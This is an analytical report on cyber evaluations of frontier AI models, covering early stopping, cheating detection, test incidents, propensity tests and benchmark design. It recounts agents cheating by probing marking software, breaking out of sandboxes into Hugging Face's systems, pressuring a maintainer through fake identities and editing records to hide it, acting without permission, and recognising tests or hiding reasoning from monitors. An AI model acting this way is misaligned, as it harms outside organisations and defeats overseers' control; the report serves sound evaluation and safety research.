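Evaluators usually decide in advance to run every task the same number of times, so they may spend money repeating tasks whose results are already clear. Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, can stop early. AISI's *Early Stopping* gives the example of skipping the remaining attempts at a task once the model has answered it correctly or incorrectly several times. A simple rule like this is risky in cyber tests because a model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row, and an attacker may need only one success.

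AISI's optstop takes a more careful approach, described in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026). It uses a hierarchical model to calculate a credible interval for the success rate on individual tasks and on whole groups of tasks. This is a range that contains the success rate with a stated probability, given the data and the model's assumptions. Optstop stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough, by default 5 percentage points wide with a probability of 97%, or when further runs have almost stopped narrowing it. Otherwise, it continues up to the planned maximum. Stopping early saves money that evaluators can spend on harder tasks or longer attempts.

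When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so it continues longer where a rare success could matter most. Tasks must also run in random order, because a series of easy tasks at the start could make a model's results look settled too soon.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and 10 attempts per task. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, with scores that differed from the full results by an average of 0.6 percentage points. It would have saved 59% to 84% where answers were marked right or wrong, and at least 93% where scores were continuous, because each continuous score carries more information. This is a reason to report how far an agent got on a cyber range as well as whether it finished.

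The nine settings used mathematics, general knowledge and writing tests, and none involved an agent attacking a computer. Their lowest success rate was about 5%, too high to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately. In a simulation of right-or-wrong tasks, the hierarchical model's 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, so a narrow interval can still miss the true value.

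Cyber suites are also much smaller. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 tasks would give 355 runs, but narrowing the interval to 5 points at a success rate of around 50% takes about 1,900 independent runs. Evaluators would have to accept a wider interval or let optstop stop when extra runs no longer help much. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that stopping early may save fewer runs in smaller designs, but that avoiding even a few can save a lot when each one is long and expensive.

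## Checking for cheating and unauthorised action during tests

A count of successful runs is useful only if the model did the task the evaluator set. A model cheats when it reaches the scored goal by a route the evaluator did not mean to allow. For example, a model might be told to recover a hidden string by exploiting a flawed program. If it instead breaks into the marking software and reads the string there, it gets full marks without having attacked the program.

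An ingenious attack on the target is a legitimate result, even if the evaluator did not expect it, because the model was asked to break in. AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as successes even though the agents used a router error that AISI had overlooked. This was reasonable because the router was part of the simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or did something the rules forbid in order to reach the goal through a shortcut. AISI does not use the word to imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

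### How often models try to cheat

Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, though only in a minority of runs. AISI had not prompted any of them to do so. The Decoder gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 is 67 out of 475 runs. If AISI ran the other models about as often, the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is larger than chance would usually produce, though repeated runs of the same tasks make this less certain. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

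The agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines other than the target (including the one they were running on) or probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

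These rates count attempts, most of which may not have affected a score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. The rates are therefore better evidence about how models behave than about errors in AISI's scores. They come from an automated monitor that can miss cases, so AISI treats them as lower bounds.

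### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also be so common that the score depends on how the evaluator treats it. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests METR used for marking. In another task, it found hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

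METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated from METR's results, this is about 19 months of progress.

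Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks. It cheats on five, and of the other five, it solves three and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating and 80% if cheating counts as success. On the longest tasks, a change of this size can shift the fitted curve substantially.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model could have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the task, which understates its ability if the shortcut was merely quicker. Counting it as success gives a stolen answer the same credit as doing the work. Discarding the runs assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs overstate its ability. In METR's case, discarding also left no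 data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research work, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. That is weaker support than a test METR ran itself. Closing the shortcuts and rerunning the same tasks would give a better answer, since it would show directly whether the model could do them without cheating.

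Cheating in a cyber evaluation can itself take hacking skill. An agent that breaks into the marking software shows some ability to attack software, even though it has not shown that it can attack the target. Evaluators should leave such a run out of the score but still report it as evidence of what the model can do.

### Reading the transcripts

To find cheating, evaluators read transcripts, which record the model's reasoning, its commands and the computer's output. A single run can take tens of millions of tokens, and a full evaluation can include hundreds of runs, so people cannot read everything closely. AISI gives the transcripts to another language model, which flags whole runs and individual actions that may be cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much it misses by checking it against examples that people had identified by hand.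 AISI has also released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to investigate and check their interpretation against the transcript.

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs, of which 100 contain cheating, and flags 90% of those and 3% of the honest ones. Reviewers then check 117 transcripts instead of 1,000, and find 90 real cases and 27 false alarms. The other ten cases remain among the 883 runs that no person has read. A random sample of 100 of those runs would have about a 30% chance of missing all ten. If the aim is only to protect a capability score, reviewers can save effort by concentrating on successful runs, because failed cheating attempts score nothing.

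Asking a model whether it cheated is less reliable than reading the record of what it did. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They sometimes described a forbidden action as permitted, which may have been a misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. It often did not mention the cheating, although in some runs a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any about the action in question.

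Transcript review works best when the forbidden action leaves an obvious trace, such as a connection to a machine outside the range. OpenAI similarly expects a monitor that sees only a model's actions to catch many highly destructive ones, but warns that subtler misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake. Reviewers can also miss contamination, because a model may recall an answer without leaving a trace. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately perform below their ability, so neither good behaviour nor a low score is conclusive.

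A review after the run can correct a score, but it comes too late to protect anyone whose systems the agent has already attacked.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations escaped the test environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. The agents had been working on difficult problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws.

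OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and network controls. It now monitors all use of Astra models with tools, including in training and evaluation, and the monitoring system can page staff who can stop a run. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, switching off safeguards to measure capability removed a protection, and the containment did not make up for it.

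Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told his staff to remember the attack as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own later that month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's evaluations. A configuration mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet, so the agents did not have to break out of it. The obvious remedy is to check for outside connections before each run.

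AISI's incident came to light on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm, but it notes that in several cases the outcome depended on someone being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

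The runs influenced one another, so nine out of 43 is not a clean estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave like this. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort.

The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. These sandboxes did not fail, and no agent tried to break out. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's. It had judged this access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its general security system detected unusual traffic on the fourth day of the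 activity, and staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The instructions may have contributed to this behaviour. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit how they used the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agents to believe that no solution existed within the scope. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had everything they needed.

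AISI has since added network controls to its ranges and requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and extra checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It announced an audit of past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. Other testers had reason to do the same, because a second independent organisation reported incidents on the same day as AISI, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

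These controls make tests less realistic. A real attacker can look things up and download software, so a model tested offline may score lower than it would in use. Mathur notes that AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which its ranges had previously allowed. Scores from before and after the change are not fully comparable, and any effect would probably make newer models look weaker. An internal copy of common tools and documentation would restore some realism without letting agents reach anyone outside.

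### Measuring what models do unasked

The incidents also led evaluators to directly measure models' propensity to take forbidden actions in cyber tasks. In a propensity test, the evaluator gives the model a legitimate job and an opportunity to do something forbidden, then records how often the model does it.

A few successes can show that a model is able to do something, but a propensity test has to estimate how often the model will do it. That rate can change with the wording of the task, its difficulty, and whether there is someone the model can ask for permission. A result therefore applies to the conditions of the test, which need to resemble those in which people will use the model.

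OpenAI built its test from the hardest ExploitGym problems because problems of that kind were central to the Hugging Face incident. It planted a second flag as a decoy on surrounding services that the agent had no authority to attack. Getting the decoy takes about as much effort as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the decoys 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

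OpenAI has published slightly different figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and the launch announcement gives 48% for what appears to be the same test. A different reasoning setting could explain the lower figure. The difference hardly affects the comparison, because GPT-6 Astra's rate is zero in all three.

That zero probably comes from a large number of runs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which would require at least 400 runs. With no attacks in 400 independent runs, the 95% interval for the true rate would go no higher than 0.9%. Chance is therefore a minor concern. It is harder to tell whether the model would behave as well elsewhere, since OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks.

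AISI designed this test in response to incidents in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It simulates a difficult cyber evaluation in which earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. Other language models generate the computer's responses, so the agent cannot reach any real system. AISI checks whether the agent carries out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

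The system card for GPT-6 Astra, published earlier in September, gives a lower figure from AISI's work of 12% (60 of 499 runs). AISI was still running follow-up experiments at that point, so a change to the scenarios or instructions is a more likely explanation for the later 29.2% than chance or stricter scoring. The later percentages would fit as few as 48 runs per model, with 14 completed attacks by GPT-6 Astra and three by GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with so few runs, a true rate of 12% would be unlikely to produce 29.2% by chance. Counting only completed attacks should lower the rate.

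The task's wording had a large effect on how often GPT-6 Astra attacked. It attacked in 12% of runs when the task did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 runs (0.4%) when AISI rewrote the task to rule out internet access more explicitly.

### Why the two tests disagree about GPT-6 Astra

The decoy test suggests that GPT-6 Astra is much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's test suggests the opposite. The system card contains several other comparisons, and they side with the decoy test:

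| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, decoy | Attack on a planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, blocked command | Attempt to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, access warnings | Search for a way round the warning | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, office software | Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, replayed coding work | Action a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |
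| AISI, supply chain | Completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The improvement varies widely between tests. GPT-6 Astra eliminated the misbehaviour on the decoys and the blocked commands, but on replayed coding work its rate is still nearly half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. One possible reason is that training removed the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knew about more thoroughly than others. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to target the decoy test, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. It built the blocked-command and warning tests after GPT-6 Astra had finished training, so the gains on those tests are good evidence that the model learned something more general than how to pass one test.

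AISI's result could still reflect a difference in ability. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model may start one and fail to finish. Ability matters less in the decoy test, which counts substantial attacks whether or not they succeed. But ability cannot fully explain AISI's result, because AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attack activity in general at a higher rate than the two older models. Publishing the rates of attempted as well as completed attacks would show how much of the gap remains when failed attempts are counted.

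A model's behaviour may also depend on whether anyone is available to give permission. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, while the older models never did. The simulation replied with an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. The model went ahead with only that message 27% of the time, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A model can thus ask for permission more often than its predecessor and still do more damage when nobody is there to answer. This situation is plausible because many companies run agents unattended.

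Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest difference to resolve because it could bias the two results in opposite directions. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it believed the environment was simulated, the 29.2% overstates what it would do on a live network. In the decoy test, it often considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. The zero understates what it would do when it suspected nothing if it left the decoys alone because it suspected a trap.

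However, a model's belief that it is in a simulation is not very reassuring, because a model that attacks whenever it thinks the target is fake is dangerous if it often mistakes real targets for fake ones. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra before release. The model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Because this awareness was so common and Apollo had only three days for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The problem seems to be growing, as thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation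 awareness than GPT-6 Astra did.

OpenAI tried to get round this by replaying real coding work. It took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo that step with simulated tools. A judging model shown the real and replayed endings mistook GPT-6 Astra's replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-6 Astra produced 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol 73. Excluding runs where either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test widened the gap slightly. This is the most realistic comparison of the set, but it covers ordinary programming, where few tasks offer any reason to attack another organisation.

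The evidence is therefore fairly strong that GPT-6 Astra respects clear restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives much less reassurance about how GPT-6 Astra would behave on a hard task with vague limits, an open connection and nobody supervising, which is close to the situation in AISI's own incident. Running both tests on the same models with the same instructions about scope would show how much the difference in results comes from the wording of those instructions.

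In June, METR gave a warning that applies to any such improvement. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Attacks on decoys leave a record whatever the model writes in its reasoning, so GPT-6 Astra did not simply hide its attacks on them. The warning matters more for misbehaviour that evaluators can identify only from a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than earlier models to write anything incriminating in its reasoning.

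Both tests also check for repeats of past failures. AISI thinks it can greatly expand this method, but says evaluators also need to spot kinds of failure that no earlier model has shown. It calls how to do this an urgent and open technical question.

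## Building harder tests before the present ones are solved

A test can rank the best models only while some of them fail it. Evaluators therefore need a harder test ready before the current one is saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell models apart. In 2026, models repeatedly saturated tests before harder ones were ready.

### How long recent tests lasted

| Test | First use | First full solution | What followed |
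|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert tasks | By 2025 | None by April 2026, when the best score was 73% | Cyber ranges |
| The Last Ones | By early 2026 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | A series of harder ranges, including Zero Energy |
| Cooling Tower | By April 2026 | May 2026, newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview | Zero Energy, though it covers only an office and research network |
| ExploitBench | By July 2026 | September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 20 newer flaws in the same software |
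| Zero Energy | By November 2026 | On first use, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | A corrected version, which AISI has announced |

The first-use dates are the latest possible ones, since evaluators may run a test privately before they publish any results.

The expert tasks went unsolved the longest. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that a model had completed one for the first time that year. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was using cyber ranges before any model had a perfect score.

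A test can still be useful after a model first solves it in full. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs, which left room to measure stronger models. Zero Energy had no period of partial success. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. The two Astra models now differ on it only in time and cost.

ExploitBench was the easiest test to replace. After OpenAI reported a score of 100%, newer flaws in the same software could replace the old ones. But newer flaws are not necessarily harder to exploit, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding in more than half of its attempts.

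Irregular notes that solved tests can still be used to confirm that a model has reached a known level, detect when a new version has become worse, and compare smaller models. For example, Zero Energy could show when open-weight models catch up with Astra. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects that to happen during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

### Why AISI's forecast failed

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and according to Engadget it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian. CursDeGuvernare reports that progress was faster than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts during the year. Since AISI had to keep raising them, each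 revision was probably too small.

Neither outlet gives a probability for the forecast or the reasoning behind it. AISI could have drawn on its time-horizon trend and the NCSC's review of the design, both of which might have suggested that the range would last.

The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours. If that was the limit of what models could do in April, and the limit doubled every 4.7 months, it would reach about 65 hours by December. It would reach about 135 hours on the steeper trend that AISI found when it gave models more tokens. We can't determine from either figure whether a model could solve Zero Energy, because a range with no known route has no human completion time to compare them with.

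The design review has a different weakness, which is that reviewers can miss a complete route in the time they have. They also reviewed AISI's design rather than the finished network, which had a router error. So faster progress than AISI expected may not fully explain why the forecast failed. Running GPT-6 Astra on the corrected range would show how much the error contributed.

A better forecast would account for how many models will attempt the test. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If each had an independent 20% chance of solving Zero Energy, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 49%, and other developers' models would raise it further.

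It would also put little weight on the failures of existing models, because both The Last Ones and Cooling Tower went from no completed runs to three in ten with a single new model or checkpoint. Partial progress is more informative. AISI could run the best available models on each part of a range as it finishes building that part, and pay human testers to attack the whole range before its first official use. Either step might also have exposed the router error.

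Finally, AISI could publish its forecasts as probabilities. If it gave each of several new ranges a 20% chance of being solved within a year, and models solved most of them, readers would know how much to trust its next forecast.

### Designs for the next tests

Zero Energy left out several things that matter in real attacks, and some groups have begun to fill the gaps. AISI is planning a new version of the range, and Irregular has described possible extensions to FrontierCyber. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) have already published *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which includes eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total.

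| Design | Status | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate starts outside and inside the network | AISI has announced it | Breaking in, apart from moving around inside |
| Stronger network isolation | AISI has announced it | Attacks without the Zero Energy shortcut |
| Automated defences and decoys | Exist in some ranges | Getting past protections and avoiding traps |
| Defenders who respond during an attack | AISI announced the aim in April, but Zero Energy has none | Whether an attack succeeds before someone stops it |
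| Penalties for triggering alerts | Irregular has proposed them | Stealth |
| Cloud and identity services | AISI acknowledges the gap | Attacks on the systems most companies now use |
| Several agents working together | Exists in OpenAI's tests of single products | Gains from dividing up the work |
| Unsolved tiers on real systems | Exist in FrontierCyber, with more devices planned | The upper limit of a model's ability |

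Starting some runs inside the network and others outside, as Mathur describes, would show which stage of an attack limits a model. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of runs from the inside and 20% from the outside. Its main difficulty is breaking in, so a company defending against it would gain most from securing its internet-facing machines. If every run started outside, evaluators would see only the 20% and could not distinguish this model from one that breaks in easily but usually fails afterward.

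Results from the inside start will not exactly predict how an agent performs after a successful break-in. Breaking in uses up some of the agent's token budget, and the agent may arrive on a different machine from the one AISI chose as the inside start. The outside start needs stronger isolation to test whether agents can break in, because the router error in the first version let them skip that step.

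### Adding defenders

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the Zero Energy results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. A range with active defenders would test this directly and might also distinguish between models that now have the same score.

Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an agent and removing it from the network. The table applies this rate to how long the Astra models took on Zero Energy.

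| Run | Time on the network | Chance of finishing before removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, fastest | 5.3 hours | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median | 15.4 hours | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra, median | 42.6 hours | 1% |

Speed would matter a lot against these defenders. The real chance of detection would also depend on what the agent was doing, and agents might behave more carefully if they knew someone was watching.

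Several of the networks that Liu and colleagues built already contain host defences, such as antivirus software, and honeypots, which are decoy machines or services that no legitimate user has a reason to access. The agents sometimes altered their attacks to get past the host defences, but they also set off honeypots and left warning signs that a defender could have noticed. The best of the six systems tested, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network. These results predate the Astra models, so they are better evidence that defended tests are practical than of what current models can do against defenders.

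Human defenders are harder to add to a test than software. They get tired, learn from earlier runs and differ in skill, so two models may face different opposition. An automated defender can respond the same way every time, but a model may find one weakness in it and exploit that in every run. Evaluators could use an automated defender for most comparisons and run a smaller number against people to check that the results carry over. They would need to report how good the defenders were, because a high score could reflect either a strong attacker or weak defenders.

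Penalties for triggering alerts are easier to add. Irregular suggests that FrontierCyber could require a model to reach its goal without setting off specified logs, alerts or rate limits. Evaluators would learn most by running each model with and without the penalty. If the penalty sharply reduces the number of alerts, the model can avoid them but normally doesn't because they aren't penalized. If the number hardly changes, the model probably lacks the skill.

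Evaluators also have to choose carefully which alerts end a run. Real security teams receive many false alarms and ignore some genuine ones, so ending a run at the first alert would make the defenders look better than most are. Counting only the alerts a team would investigate is more realistic, though it takes more judgement.

### Cloud services, groups of agents and real devices

Zero Energy has no cloud services, so it cannot measure attacks on them. An attacker who steals a valid login for such a service may be able to read email and copy files without accessing a computer in the company's office.

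A cloud range is difficult to build because the real services belong to someone else. Evaluators could rent accounts from a provider, but an agent that strayed outside them would be attacking a real company, and the provider might change its services between tests of different models. A simulated copy would be safer and more repeatable, but it might lack the flaws or defences of the original. AgentCyberRange has some of what a cloud range would need, including internal wikis, AI applications and the systems companies use to build and release software automatically.

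Groups of agents are easier to test, since evaluators can put several on an existing range. OpenAI has already used subagents against individual products. On a network, agents could examine different machines at the same time. If two agents finished a 15.4-hour attack in half the time, their chance of finishing before the security team in the example above removed them would rise from 20% to 44%. But if two agents were also twice as likely to be noticed in each hour, the advantage would disappear. A fair comparison would give the group the same total tokens as a single agent, so that teamwork is the only difference.

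FrontierCyber already has challenges that no model has solved. Some of its phone challenges begin with only an incoming text message. The agent must gain control of the phone without the owner tapping anything, and keep control after the phone restarts. Irregular plans to add embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) and peripheral hardware, where a weakness may lie in a radio, a sensor or a companion app. Such tests could remain hard for longer than a simulated network because manufacturers keep making their products more secure. But they can also become easier without warning, because, as Irregular points out, an Elite-level attack may become routine once others publish the tools and techniques it depends on.

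### Secret tests and open ones

Keeping a test secret can protect it from contamination, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator's account of how hard it is. When Irregular introduced its private suite of attack scenarios, for example, it said that no model it had tested had solved any of them. Readers could not check whether the models failed because the attacks were difficult or because the scenarios contained mistakes. Secrecy also does not ensure that a test will last. Zero Energy was unpublished, and models still solved it the first time it was used.

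Liu and colleagues argue that researchers can't spot new dangers early if few of them have access to realistic networks. They contrast their own ranges with The Last Ones, which AISI used for a study but did not release as a public benchmark. Anyone can download the Liu team's networks, rerun the attacks and look for errors, so a mistake like Zero Energy's would have many more people looking for it.

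The main drawback of openness is that the next generation of models may train on the solutions. A developer could even train a model directly on an open range, since it comes with targets and automatic scoring. That would raise the model's score and, unlike ordinary contamination, might also improve its real ability to attack systems.

Public and private tests suit different purposes. A government deciding how urgently to prepare for attacks needs a test that models have not been trained on, while researchers improving the methods need one they can inspect in full. To serve both, an evaluator could publish the design, the scoring software and some example networks, keep the networks it uses for official results private, and let a second organisation inspect those in confidence. It could also make the public and private networks equally difficult and compare a model's scores on each. If earlier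 models scored about the same on both but a new one scored 80% on the public networks and 50% on the private ones, the new model would probably be recalling solutions to the public ones.

### Building tests as fast as developers release models

Zero Energy took five months to build, and Irregular had been working on FrontierCyber for six months when it introduced the benchmark. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI released a stronger model about every ten weeks. At that pace, two new models appear while evaluators build one range. To have a new range ready for each release, evaluators would need to build about three at once, each hard enough for a model two releases ahead of the best one available when work on it began.

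Evaluators can save time by designing a network whose difficulty they can change. Liu and colleagues do this with hints. At the hardest level, an agent attacking a network receives only the address of the first machine. The next level adds a map, and the easiest names specific flaws. GPT-5.5's success rate on these tasks rose from 31.7% to 46.3% with more concrete hints. Evaluators can use the easier levels to find which part of the work limits a weaker model, then withdraw the hints as models improve. They could also vary the defences, running the same network first without a security team and later with one.

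Models could also help build cyber ranges by writing the software settings for hundreds of machines, inventing employees and their e-mails, and generating the everyday activity that Zero Energy lacked. They could attack each draft to find mistakes before the official test. AISI already uses language models to generate the computer's responses in its supply-chain test, although GPT-6 Astra sometimes detected errors in that simulation.

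A model that builds tests may bias them in its own favor. If it plants the kinds of weakness it is best at finding, it and closely related models will have an advantage over other models. It may also leave out weaknesses it can't identify, so the test would miss new abilities. And if the developer keeps records of how the test was built, these could end up in a later model's training data.

Evaluators can measure the first of these biases by having two models each build a set of tasks and then testing both models on both sets. Suppose the results are as follows:

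| | Tasks built by model A | Tasks built by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 70% | 50% |
| Model B's score | 50% | 60% |

Model A scores 20 points higher on its own tasks than on model B's, and model B scores 10 points higher on its own than on A's, so the average advantage on a model's own tasks is 15 points. Because both models attempt both sets, a harder set or a stronger model does not distort this average. The calculation would not detect a bias that both models share, so evaluators would still need some tasks that people built without help from models.

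For now, the safest jobs to give models are those whose results people or software can check. For example, a model can fill a network with realistic files, and an engineer can inspect a sample. Irregular uses a model to help analyse transcripts, guided by examples that experts have graded, but does not rely on it to verify a full solution.

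## Estimating the risk that a test result implies

A model that takes over a test network could probably help an attacker take over a similar real one. To estimate the harm, analysts also need to know how many people would use the model to attack, how often they would try, how many attempts would get past safeguards and defenders, and how much damage each success would do. These quantities can matter more than the test score. A model that doubled the success rate of an attack nobody wanted to carry out would add no risk. But losses could rise tenfold if a model let every criminal gang attack ten times as many companies, even with the same success rate.

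Analysts also have to exclude harm that would have happened anyway. Marginal risk, as Zhang explains, is how much a new model adds to the risk from tools already available to attackers, so it depends on the alternatives at the time. The first freely available model able to take over a small company's network could add a lot of risk. A tenth model with the same ability would get the same score but add very little risk.

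### Trials with human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give people the same hacking tasks, choose at random who may use a model, and compare the results. Without random assignment, the people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or more determined than the rest.

RAND, an American research institute, ran such a trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The 157 participants attempted three attack chains involving network operations, operating system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Half of them could use AI tools. The models in the trial included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

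| Effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Completion of the easiest chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The estimates of uplift in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in speed. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

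The trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If 30% of novices could complete the easiest chain alone and 48% could complete it with a model, researchers would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, even counting the technical participants. The harder chains also provided little evidence, because a task that nearly everyone fails can't show whether the model helped.

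The speed comparison covers only people who completed a challenge. If AI helped weaker novices finish, their slow times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide some of AI's benefit.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the model gave people basic skills, motivation or both. If so, a chatbot's main effect may be that more people attempt attacks, and a capability test can't measure that.

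Because of their safeguards, the models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI access, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore came closer to measuring what an ordinary user would get from a commercial product. An attacker using an open-weight model with the refusals removed might gain more.

### When an agent does the work

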